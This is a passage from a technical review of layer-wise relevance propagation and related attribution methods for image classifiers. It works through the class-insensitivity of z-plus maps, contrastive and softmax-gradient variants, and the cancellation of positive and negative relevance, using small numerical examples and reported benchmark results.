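Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that this does happen. They used z-plus in every layer but the first on the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph they explained the three most probable classes, and then ten classes picked at random from the top hundred, and the maps were almost identical. In photographs of zebras and elephants together, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

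Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity of the maps across classes to the network's pattern of active neurons. Whichever class is being explained, relevance can pass only through active neurons and, in max-pooling layers, only through the neuron with the largest value in each region. This can't be the whole cause, because LRP-0 is restricted to the same neurons and its maps change with the class.

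Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, located the cause in the missing minus signs. Each z-plus layer multiplies the relevances above it by a matrix Z⁺, whose entry for neurons i and j is the share of j's relevance that goes to i. No entry is negative. For a network with n layers, the relevance at the input is

R_input = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Z_n⁺ · R_output

Choosing another class changes only R_output. Their theorem is about long products of this kind. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and assume that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Then the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which one can write as c γᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. Applied to any vector v, it gives

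c γᵀ v = (γᵀ v) · c

The bracket is a single number, so the result always points along c. Choosing a different class can change the size of the map and flip its overall sign, but not its pattern.

The proof can be pictured by treating the columns of the first matrix as arrows that span a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix mixes these arrows with non-negative weights, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each further matrix until only one direction is left. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, it narrowed exponentially fast.

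In a network with two neurons per layer, one rule might pass 3/4 of each neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 1/4 to the other. A signed rule might instead pass 3/2 to the neuron directly below and −1/2 to the other. Both pairs add up to 1, so both rules conserve relevance.

| Layers passed | Non-negative, class 1 | Non-negative, class 2 | Signed, class 1 | Signed, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
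| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 | 4.5, −3.5 | −3.5, 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 | 512.5, −511.5 | −511.5, 512.5 |

The non-negative rule halves the difference between the classes at every layer. The signed rule doubles it, which keeps the classes distinct but produces very large positive and negative numbers.

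A few negative values don't always stop the difference between the classes from shrinking. Suppose the first neuron sends 1.2 of its relevance to the first neuron below and −0.2 to the second, while the second neuron sends 0.8 to the first neuron below and 0.2 to the second. The difference still shrinks to 40% of its previous size at each layer.

#### Measuring the convergence

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues had to measure how close they come to the limit. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both down, and computed the cosine similarity of the results a and b at every layer:

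cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two have the same direction and differ only in scale, whatever their difference at the top. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

All but two of the methods that change the backward pass reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. With z-plus, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

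The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it produces negative relevance. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, so the evidence here is purely experimental. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Even larger values prevented convergence and made the maps rather noisy. So blue in an alpha-beta map doesn't show that the map is specific to its class.

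Sixt and colleagues also tested this explanation on DeepLIFT, whose rule lets positive relevance turn into negative relevance and back as it passes through the weights. When they blocked this exchange and propagated each sign separately, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that mixing the signs, not merely having both, helps prevent convergence.

They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph on VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

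Convolutional layers slow the convergence because each neuron sees only a small patch, so relevance at first converges separately at each location. This is why the mixture of z-plus below and LRP-0 on top can still respond to the class on VGG-16. But Sixt and colleagues found that the mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole image.

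They suggest some reasons why so few people had noticed. Nobody knows the true explanation of a prediction, so it is easy to blame an odd map on the network. The usual image collections also show one kind of object per picture. In some applications, the problem may do little harm. For detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, for example, local low-level features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

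### Two replies

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that the rank-1 theorem is too narrow. It doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU, even though the resulting maps look and behave much like z-plus maps. Zheng and colleagues group both methods as negative filtering rules, which set some weights or neurons to zero during the backward pass. This increases the overlap (the inner product) between the backward signal and the layer's activations.

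Their first theorem covers a network with one large hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction. In this network, a negative filtering rule approximately recovers the input. Every active hidden neuron has a weight vector on the same side as the input. The gradient adds some of these vectors and subtracts others, which produces noise. The rule keeps only the vectors that the gradient adds, so their components perpendicular to the input cancel and the sum points towards the input.

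On VGG-16 with random weights, the filtered maps resembled the photograph. With trained weights, they kept the outline of the object but lost much of the background, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to background features failing to activate the higher neurons. They conclude that such a map shows which input information the network uses, and that one shouldn't read its values as scores. On this view, the map both looks sensible and ignores the class because it is partly a copy of the picture.

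They also tried to distinguish their explanation from that of Sixt and colleagues. If the lower layers have rank 1, no change to the upper weights should alter the pattern of the map. Replacing the upper weights with random ones left the pattern largely intact. But when they instead deleted most of the weights, keeping 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, much of the map's content disappeared.

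This counts against a strong version of the rank-1 account, in which the upper layers make no difference. It is less of a problem for the theorem, which excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, because deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce both. It also fits the observation that convolutional layers converge location by location, since a location that receives no relevance from above appears dark.

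Binder, Weber and colleagues respond to different evidence, the randomisation test. In this test, researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, from the top layer downwards, and check whether the map changes. Maps from LRP and guided backpropagation change little, which critics took as proof that these methods don't depend on the network. Binder and colleagues object both to how the test randomises the weights and to how it checks for changes in the map.

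Their first objection is to the measure, SSIM. It contains the covariance of the two maps, so a method can score very well by producing noise, and a map of random pixels would get the best score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass.

The second objection is that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. Features that the untouched lower layers do not respond to must stay irrelevant, whatever the layers above them do. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers, and randomising one of its layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep dominating the output under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about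 a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one.

Zheng and colleagues dispute this last explanation. They propagated relevance from only the strongest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest tenth of its positive activations. The two maps differed when they started from low layers but were nearly the same when they started from high layers, so large activations can't be essential to the effect.

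The critique is a persuasive argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues take it no further than that. They accept that an explanation should respond to the network's parameters, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. But the critique doesn't answer the objection that z-plus ignores the class. Comparing the maps for "cat" and "spaniel" involves a single trained network and no random weights. Noise can lower SSIM, but it can't explain a value close to 1.

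### Subtracting the rival classes

If two class maps are almost the same, their difference should show what is specific to each. Gu and colleagues built contrastive LRP on this idea. They compute the ordinary map R for the target class and a second map R_dual for its opposite, and keep the positive part of the difference:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

In the first version, the opposite of "zebra" is all the other classes together. With N classes and a target score of S, each of the others starts with S/(N − 1). In the second version, the opposite is the zebra neuron with the signs of its incoming weights reversed. Under z-plus, this sends relevance to exactly the neurons that lowered the zebra score, so the subtraction brings negative evidence back in at the top layer. The subtraction gives that evidence a total of −S, however weak it was, and the final step removes every pixel where it outweighs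 the positive evidence.

Before this step, both maps sum to S, so their difference sums to zero. A contrastive map therefore no longer divides the score among the pixels.

In the photographs of zebras and elephants, the contrastive maps marked only the correct animal. Gu and colleagues also tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet images by covering a 9 × 9-pixel patch around each map's highest point and measuring how far the output for the correct class fell.

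| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain on VGG-16 is small, and guided backpropagation, which is insensitive to the class, beats all the other methods on that network. So this test is weak evidence of whether a method can tell classes apart. Sixt and colleagues add that subtraction does not change the convergence. In the two-neuron example, the two values of the difference after ten layers are about 0.001 and −0.001, and they look substantial only after rescaling.

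#### Weighting rivals by their probability

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) object to penalising every rival class equally. In their toy network, a hidden neuron strongly supports the target, but the penalties from two rivals cancel its relevance completely, so the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

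A small numerical example shows the same error. Suppose a target scores 4, with contributions of 2 each from neurons a and b. One rival scores 3, all from neuron c, and another scores only 0.1, all from a. Contrastive LRP gives each rival −2. The second rival hardly matters to the prediction, but its entire −2 goes to a. That leaves a with 0, b with 2 and c with −2, which becomes 0 in the final map. The map therefore omits a's contribution, which was half of the evidence for the target.

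Iwana and colleagues instead start from the gradient of the softmax. If ŷ_t is the target's probability and ŷ_n that of a rival, the starting relevances are

- target: ŷ_t (1 − ŷ_t)
- each rival: −ŷ_t ŷ_n

These starting relevances also add up to zero, but each rival's penalty now depends on its probability. In the example, the probabilities are about 0.720, 0.265 and 0.015, and the starting relevances are 0.201, −0.191 and −0.011. Neuron a then gets 0.090 and b gets 0.101, which nearly matches their equal contributions. But if the rivals are all equally probable, the method starts from the same proportions as contrastive LRP and produces the same errors.

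A test on VGG-16 with 50,000 images again covered the most relevant patch. At every patch size, covering the patch chosen by softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability of the correct class more than covering the one chosen by LRP or contrastive LRP. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, did slightly better than softmax-gradient LRP for patches of 5 × 5 pixels or larger.

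A second test is more telling because it explains the second most probable class, which is often another object in the picture. Softmax-gradient LRP performed best at every patch size. Covering the patch that ordinary LRP ranked highest made the explained class more probable, probably because that patch showed the main object, whose class competes with the explained one.

The method fails when the target fills the whole image. It also fails when the target is a minor part of the scene, such as the chocolate sauce in one photograph, because penalties from the other objects overwhelm it.

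#### Competition at each pixel

Subtraction also removes features that two classes share. A zebra and a horse both have hooves, and hooves are perfectly good evidence for "zebra" when the alternative is "bus". Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, therefore let the classes compete at each pixel. They compute a map H_k for every class k in a chosen set K and apply a softmax across the classes at pixel p:

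M_c(p) = exp(H_c(p)/0.1) / Σ_k exp(H_k(p)/0.1)

The new map keeps H_c(p) · M_c(p) wherever M_c(p) exceeds the chance level 1/|K| by more than 0.01, and is zero elsewhere. Suppose a hoof has a value of 0.5 for both "zebra" and "horse" and 0.1 for "bus". Its weight is about 0.495 for each animal, above the chance level of 0.333, so the hoof stays in both maps.

To test this, Walter and colleagues arranged ImageNet photographs into 12,500 two-by-two grids and measured how much of each map fell in the correct quarter. On ResNet-50, competition raised the figure from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation and from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM, the coarse map on its own. Input×Gradient, which matches LRP-0 in ReLU networks, improved only from 0.40 to 0.56.

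The grid is a somewhat favorable test of the method, because K consisted of the four classes in the picture. On ordinary MS-COCO scenes the average gain was 0.04, compared with 0.24 on the grids. When the classes in the picture are unknown, Walter and colleagues suggest using the most probable classes together with the least probable one, or just the single most probable and least probable classes.

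The final version, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (ICML 2026), extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and seven network architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two. Walter and colleagues identify the use of a single logit as a main cause of unspecific maps. This complements the rank-1 result, because a feature that raises every logit equally also gets positive relevance for every class under LRP-0, even though it doesn't change the probabilities.

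Competition sharpens the positive evidence but is a poor way to find evidence against a class. Under the 2025 formula, a pixel that scores −0.5 for the target and 0.1 for a single rival has a weight of about 0.002, so it drops out of the target's map. A pixel that scores −0.1 for the target and −0.5 for the rival stays in the map as negative, even though it favours the target over the rival.

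## When positive and negative contributions cancel

Opposite signs can offset each other at three points in LRP, with different effects on the map:

- Inside a neuron, positive and negative contributions can add up to almost nothing. LRP-0 divides by the neuron's total, so the messages to its inputs can become very large.
- A neuron lower down receives messages from several higher neurons. If these have opposite signs, they can leave it with a relevance near zero, even when it has a strong influence on the score.
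- After the backward pass, software often adds up the relevances of several inputs before displaying them, for example the three colour channels of a pixel. Opposite signs can cancel in that sum too.

### Totals close to zero

When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they noted that, for a given relevance, dividing by the neuron's total can make LRP-0 messages grow without limit as that total approaches zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still describes the rule as numerically unstable near zero.

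In a ReLU network, the size of the problem depends on whether the denominator in the backward pass includes the bias. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a bias of 1. Its activation is 1.01, and if it feeds into the score with a weight of 1, its relevance is also 1.01. If the denominator includes the bias, the messages are 3 and −2.99, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is only 0.01, and the messages are 303 and −301.99, which still add up to 1.01.

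LRP-epsilon is of limited help. With the bias left out and ε at 0.1, the messages are still about 27.5 and −27.5, and ε absorbs over 90% of the neuron's relevance. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues offer as an alternative that doesn't leak relevance, never adds positive and negative contributions together in a denominator. With α = 2 and β = 1, again without the bias, the messages are 2.02 and −1.01.

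Before turning to optimal transport, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried to remove the division by small totals altogether. Their rule divides by the number of inputs M_j instead:

R_(i←j) = z_ij · R_j / M_j

A further factor then scales the sum of the messages according to how many neurons i feeds. In the example, the messages are about 1.515 and −1.510. The messages from neuron j add up to R_j times the average contribution to j. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a multiplicative factor, but the factor differs between neurons. Neurons with large totals therefore pass on more of their relevance than neurons with small ones, and the map no longer divides the score as LRP-0 does.

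Relative LRP was tested on a classifier of cats and dogs with 98% accuracy. When all but the 15% of inputs with the highest relevance were set to zero, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP rules. On ResNet-50, LRP-epsilon overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, and values that large gave poor maps. Relative LRP still needs a division at ResNet's skip connections, where it rescales two branches before adding them.

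Some of the instability they report may come from their version of the older rules. Their formulas for LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon omit the bias from the denominator, and the LRP-epsilon formula adds ε even to negative totals, which can bring the denominator closer to zero. Relative LRP still sums signed messages at each lower neuron, where they can cancel.

### An input that matters and scores zero

A network for the smaller of two numbers shows how messages cancel. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use it to motivate a new rule for their method DeepLIFT. For non-negative inputs,

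min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, the hidden neuron h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) is 1, and the output i₁ − h is 3 − 1 = 2. Setting i₁ to zero changes the output to 0 − ReLU(−2) = 0, and setting i₂ to zero changes it to 3 − ReLU(3) = 0, so removing either input removes the whole output.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 2 at the output, the sum of contributions of 3 from i₁ and −1 from h. It assigns (3/2) × 2 = 3 directly to i₁ and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 to h. The contributions to h are 3 from i₁ and −2 from i₂, which total 1, so LRP-0 redistributes h's relevance as (3/1) × (−1) = −3 to i₁ and (−2/1) × (−1) = 2 to i₂. The two relevances assigned to i₁ cancel, so i₁ ends with 0 and i₂ ends with the whole score of 2.

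The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives the same result with larger numbers. At the output, i₁ is the only positive contributor and gets 2 × 2 = 4, while h gets −1 × 2 = −2. Then h passes 2 × (−2) = −4 to i₁ and −1 × (−2) = 2 to i₂.

The z-plus rule gives the opposite answer. It sends the full 2 to i₁ and nothing to h, so no relevance ever reaches i₂.

| Rule | To i₁ directly | To i₁ through h | Relevance of i₁ | Relevance of i₂ |
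|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| z-plus | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows add up to 2. Only RevealCancel, the new DeepLIFT rule, gives both inputs credit.

### Averaging over two orders

With (0, 0) as DeepLIFT's reference input, RevealCancel splits the change in a neuron's total into a positive part P and a negative part N. It then asks how much each part changes the neuron's output f when it comes first and when it comes second, and takes the average. If x⁰ is the neuron's total at the reference input, the positive part gets

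½ [f(x⁰ + P) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + N + P) − f(x⁰ + N)]

and the negative part gets the same expression with P and N swapped.

For h, x⁰ is 0, P is 3 and N is −2:

- The positive part raises h from 0 to 3 if it comes first. If it comes second, it raises the total from −2 to 1, and so raises h from 0 to 1. The average of 3 and 1 is 2.
- The negative part leaves h at 0 if it comes first. If it comes second, it lowers h from 3 to 1. The average of 0 and −2 is −1.

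These add up to 1, the value of h. The weight from h to the output is −1, so i₁ gets −2 through h and i₂ gets 1. i₁ also gets 3 through its direct connection to the output, so both inputs end up with 1.

The idea comes from the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among the players in a game. Each player gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. For min(3, 2), the first input to join adds nothing and the second adds 2, so each averages 1, as under RevealCancel. Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute in a large network. RevealCancel treats all the positive parts at a neuron as one player and all the negative parts as another. It therefore needs only one backward pass, but it usually only approximates the Shapley values.

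Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) express RevealCancel, z-plus and the alpha-beta rule in one formula in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. All three split a neuron's output into a positive and a negative part, but they set the sizes of those parts differently. At h, RevealCancel and the alpha-beta rule happen to give the same split, 2 and −1. If i₂ were 1, h would be 2, and RevealCancel would split it into 2.5 and −0.5. The alpha-beta rule would give 4 and −2, doubling the negative part even though the negative contribution had halved. The z-plus rule would give 2 and 0.

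Deng and colleagues consider z-plus and the alpha-beta rule unsuitable for attribution. They object that z-plus assigns positive features effects that belong partly to negative ones, and that the alpha-beta rule has a similar fault. Their proofs use Taylor expansions, which a ReLU doesn't have at its kink, so strictly speaking, the analysis covers only networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function. It also assumes that an interaction's effect should be divided among its features, which may not matter to someone who only wants to find the object in a photograph.

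RevealCancel can also credit a feature that switches a neuron off. In one version of the setter example, the red coat's −4 outweighed the curly ears' 3 and switched the spaniel neuron off, so LRP assigned the coat no relevance. If the reference input has neither feature, RevealCancel splits the neuron's output of 0 into 1.5 from the ears and −1.5 from the coat. The neuron's weight in the score is −1, so the ears get −1.5 and the coat gets 1.5.

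This is a drawback when the inputs to a silent neuron are noise. In that case, Shrikumar and colleagues prefer DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule, which assigns zero to a neuron's positive and negative inputs if the neuron's output has not changed from the reference. On the minimum network, however, Rescale has the same problem as LRP-0 and gives 0 and 2.

#### Tests on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested RevealCancel on handwritten digits, using a network with 99.2% accuracy. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, for instance, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for "8". They then erased the highest-ranked pixels, up to 157 (a fifth of the image), and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target. Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel outperformed the other backpropagation methods they tried, and replacing it with Rescale in some layers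 made the results worse. They used Input×Gradient as a stand-in for LRP-0 and didn't test the alpha-beta rule.

Their second test is closer to the minimum example. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. They trained a network to detect GATA1's pattern, TAL1's pattern, and whether both were present. Each pattern is necessary for the third task, so a good explanation should give each a positive score.

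Input×Gradient, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both TAL1 and GATA1 patterns. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never did, but the latter also gave TAL1's pattern positive scores on the task of detecting GATA1. Using RevealCancel throughout the network added noise, so the cleanest maps came from using it in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the two convolutional layers. Because the simulation fixed in advance which patterns mattered, these results are good evidence that the scores of zero or less were errors. But the sequences were much simpler than real genomes, and the network had only three layers with weights.

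### Large values of both signs on the same pixels

Cancellation also seems to be common in trained networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures it by adding up the sizes of a neuron's positive and negative effects and dividing by the size of their net effect, so a ratio of 1 means nothing cancels. For the 128 neurons of one layer, the ratio was about three times as large over all 16,384 paths through the next two layers as over the 128 connections to the next layer. Three networks trained from different random starting weights gave nearly the same result. These effects are averages over the images of a class, not LRP relevances, but they suggest that looking at single connections understates how much cancels.

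Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, found a similar pattern in LRP maps of VGG-16. They propagated relevance through the positive contributions alone and then through the negative ones alone. The largest values in both maps fell on the same parts of the object. When they combined the two with α = 2 and β = 1, much of the relevance cancelled, leaving a scatter of positive and negative points close together.

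They explain that both positive and negative messages grow in size with the lower neuron's activation. A very active neuron therefore receives a large share of the positive relevance from some higher neurons and of the negative relevance from others. Its total relevance can be close to zero even though it strongly influences the layer above.

Relative attributing propagation (RAP), their alternative, ranks neurons by the size of their contributions and largely ignores the sign. It has three steps:

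1. Just below the output, it replaces each relevance with its absolute value and rescales the results to keep the total. Relevances of 3 and −1 become 1.5 and 0.5.
2. In the layers below, the positive contributions to a neuron share its full relevance. The negative contributions also get a positive amount, which is larger the more of the neuron's total contribution size they make up.
3. The layer has now received too much relevance, so RAP subtracts the excess in equal parts from all the active neurons. The least influential ones end up below zero.

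Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 3 has contributions of 5.4, 0.6 and −4 from three active neurons. The positive contributions split the 3 in proportion to their size, so they get 2.7 and 0.3. The negative one makes up 40% of the total absolute size, so it gets 40% of 3, or 1.2. These shares add up to 4.2, which is 1.2 too much. Subtracting 0.4 from each leaves 2.3, −0.1 and 0.8.

The input that lowered the neuron by 4 now has positive relevance, and the input that raised it by 0.6 has negative relevance. In a RAP map, negative relevance means that a feature had little influence, not that it was evidence against the class, so a reader used to LRP would misread the blue areas.

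RAP works well by its own standard. Nam and colleagues compared the positive area of each VGG-16 map with the outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, using a score where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| RAP | 62.2 |
| Pattern attribution | 58.1 |
| z-plus | 55.8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 50.9 |
| Input×Gradient | 44.0 |

RAP came close to the best method built specifically to outline objects, which scored 64.2. In another test, the researchers blacked out up to 4,000 pixels, starting with the most negative. The network's accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other signed methods.

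That result supports reading RAP's negative pixels as unimportant. Removing evidence against a class should change the class's score, usually by raising it, so this isn't a fair test of such evidence. A map does well on the overlap test if it highlights the main object, whichever class it explains, and the same is true of the tests in which z-plus did well.

### Cancellation in the display

A colour photograph has three input values per pixel, but a heatmap usually shows one. If the relevances of the red, green and blue channels are 5, −3 and −2, their sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Nyiri and Gibaru add the channels in this way and then rank pixels by the absolute value of the sum, so this pixel would still score 0. Adding the absolute values of the channels instead would give 10.

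Their own tests suggest that inputs with negative relevance matter. When they kept a growing share of the pixels in handwritten digits, starting with the most positive relevance and ending with the most negative, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the share grew from about 20% to 80%. On the images of cats and dogs, accuracy rose sharply after 80%, as they added the inputs with the lowest relevance. When they ranked the digits' pixels by the absolute value of their relevance under relative LRP, the top 5% were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit.

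Some methods suppress disagreement on purpose. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, computes the size of the signed sum for each cell of the video, divides it by the sum of the sizes, and multiplies the cell's score by the square of this ratio. If a cell has values of 5 and −3, the ratio is 2/8, and its score falls from 2 to 0.125. This makes sense if disagreement between parts of the network is mostly noise. If the two values are competing evidence, the map hides the conflict even more thoroughly than a plain sum would. (Text models raise the same problem when software adds relevance over the many numbers that encode a word.)

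Pooling is the easiest cancellation to fix, since the separate values exist and the software only has to show them.

### Is zero the right answer?

LRP-0's answer for the minimum network is defensible. The input i₁ added 3 to the output directly and subtracted 3 through h, so its net share of the score is 0. As long as i₂ stays at 2, i₁ can take any value from 2 upwards without changing the output, because i₂ limits the result.

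Integrated gradients, which doesn't use LRP's messages, also attributes the minimum of two inputs entirely to the smaller one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who developed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare it with the Shapley value on the minimum of 1 and 3 and find it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The case against giving i₁ a relevance of zero is that the output would have been 0 without i₁, and someone who sees the zero will probably conclude that the network didn't use i₁. That conclusion would be safe if the network had no ReLU. The score would then be i₁ − (i₁ − i₂), which is just i₂, so i₁ would never affect it and the zero would be correct in every sense. On the input (3, 2), h would still be 1, and LRP-0 would send exactly the same messages: 3 and −3 to i₁, and 2 to i₂.

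LRP-0 gives the two networks the same scores at this input because an active ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The networks differ only when i₁ falls below i₂. RevealCancel assigns 1 and 1 in the first network and 0 and 2 in the second because it also evaluates h with one of its inputs missing. So a score of zero from LRP-0 correctly describes how the output divides at this input, but it is weak evidence that the network ignored the feature.

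Contributions that cancel are not necessarily noise. In language models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies some attention heads (units that move information between words) that raise the answer's score and others that lower it. The heads that lower the score affect how often the model gets the task right. In 20 of 27 cases, their effect came mainly from the examples and question in the prompt, so it depended on the input.

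#### Reporting two totals

An obvious remedy is to report positive and negative relevance separately. *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2024) offers a "contrastive mode" that gives every unit one total for support and another for opposition. For the minimum network, LRP-0 with two totals would show 3 and −3 for i₁. Readers could then at least see that the zero came from two large effects and distinguish i₁ from an input with no connection to the output.

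But the version without the ReLU would also show 3 and −3. The reader can see from the two totals that contributions have cancelled, and still has to change the input and rerun the network to find out whether the cancellation matters.

A method also has to carry separate positive and negative totals through every layer. If i₁ were a hidden neuron fed by pixels, its relevance of 0 would pass nothing down to them, and both of their totals would be zero unless they received relevance by another route. DLBacktrace does carry both totals, but according to its published algorithm, each neuron passes on the two totals it received, however strong its own positive and negative contributions are. The size of the negative total therefore doesn't depend on how strongly contributions inside the network oppose each other.

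Finally, the positive and negative totals depend on how a network is built. Suppose we add two neurons to the minimum network that both copy i₁, and give them weights of 100 and −100 to the output. The function is unchanged and i₁ still nets to 0, but its two totals are now 303 and −303. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related objection to LRP and DeepLIFT, using two networks that compute the same function but get different scores. The net relevance from LRP-0 avoids this problem wherever it equals Input×Gradient, because the gradient depends only on the function. The two totals can still differ, so comparing their sizes between networks means little.

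## What it means for evidence to be missing

In the score s = A − B, B is missing when one input has the value 0. In a trained classifier, "B is missing" can describe three different situations:

- A zero input is an input feature whose value happens to be 0, such as a blank pixel or an unticked box on a form.
- A silent detector is a hidden neuron that responds to some feature and outputs 0 for the current input.
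- An absent concept appears nowhere in the input and would have lowered the score if it had, such as a spaniel's snout in a photograph of a setter.

The toy score is a little misleading because all three coincide in it but differ in a photograph. A picture of a setter contains no spaniel's snout, although hardly any of its pixels are exactly 0. A black nose can be present even when its pixels are very close to 0.

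A zero input can mean that a measurement was zero or that it is missing. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers can't simply remove an input from a trained network. They have to use some ordinary value to stand for "missing", and the network can't distinguish it from a real measurement with the same value. If a hospital record uses 0 for tests that nobody ran, a patient with no alcohol in the blood looks the same as a patient whose blood nobody tested.

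Silent detectors are harder to interpret because a ReLU neuron outputs 0 whether its total is −0.1 or −100. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) compared the images that give a neuron its lowest total with those that give it its highest. In the first layer of an image classifier, the two sets looked like opposites, for example with their colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one from the other, but they could not do so for later layers.

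Hamblin and colleagues found it more useful to look at images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. For a neuron that detects curves, some of these images contained a curve at the right angle in one place and an opposing curve in another. So a detector can be silent even when the image contains what it detects. The spaniel neuron was silent because the red coat's −4 outweighed the curly ears' 3. Hamblin and colleagues explain a neuron's total before the ReLU. For the spaniel neuron that total is −1, and explaining it would show both the 3 and the −4. LRP could start from that total too, but when it starts from the class score, the silent neuron receives no relevance to pass back to its inputs.

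### Encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues give absent concepts a formal definition. Let C be 1 if the input contains a certain concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be the rest of the input. A neuron j encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

f_j(x, C = 1) < f_j(x, C = 0)

where f_j is the neuron's activation. The definition compares the actual input with one to which somebody has added the concept and changed nothing else. For real photographs this is an idealisation, since a snout has to cover something, and taking one out means filling the gap with something else. The concept also doesn't need a name. Any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way will do.

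Whether a neuron encodes the absence of a feature depends on the context x. When A is present, adding B lowers the output of the neuron ReLU(A − B) from 1 to 0, so the neuron encodes the absence of B. Without A, the output is 0 whether or not B is present, so the neuron doesn't encode B's absence in that context.

To prove that networks can encode absences, Hesse and colleagues construct an upper neuron that encodes the absence of a feature B. They start with a lower neuron that responds to B and connect it to the upper neuron with a negative weight. This connection alone can't activate the upper neuron, because ReLU(−B) is always 0. The upper neuron also needs a source of positive activation for B to reduce, and they describe three. In the table, A, C and D are other features, all present with a value of 1.

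| Source of positive activation | Upper neuron | Output if B is absent | Output if B is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature | ReLU(A − B) | 1 | 0 |
| An average of the layer below | ReLU((A + B + C + D)/4 − B) | 0.75 | 0 |
| The bias | ReLU(1 − B) | 1 | 0 |

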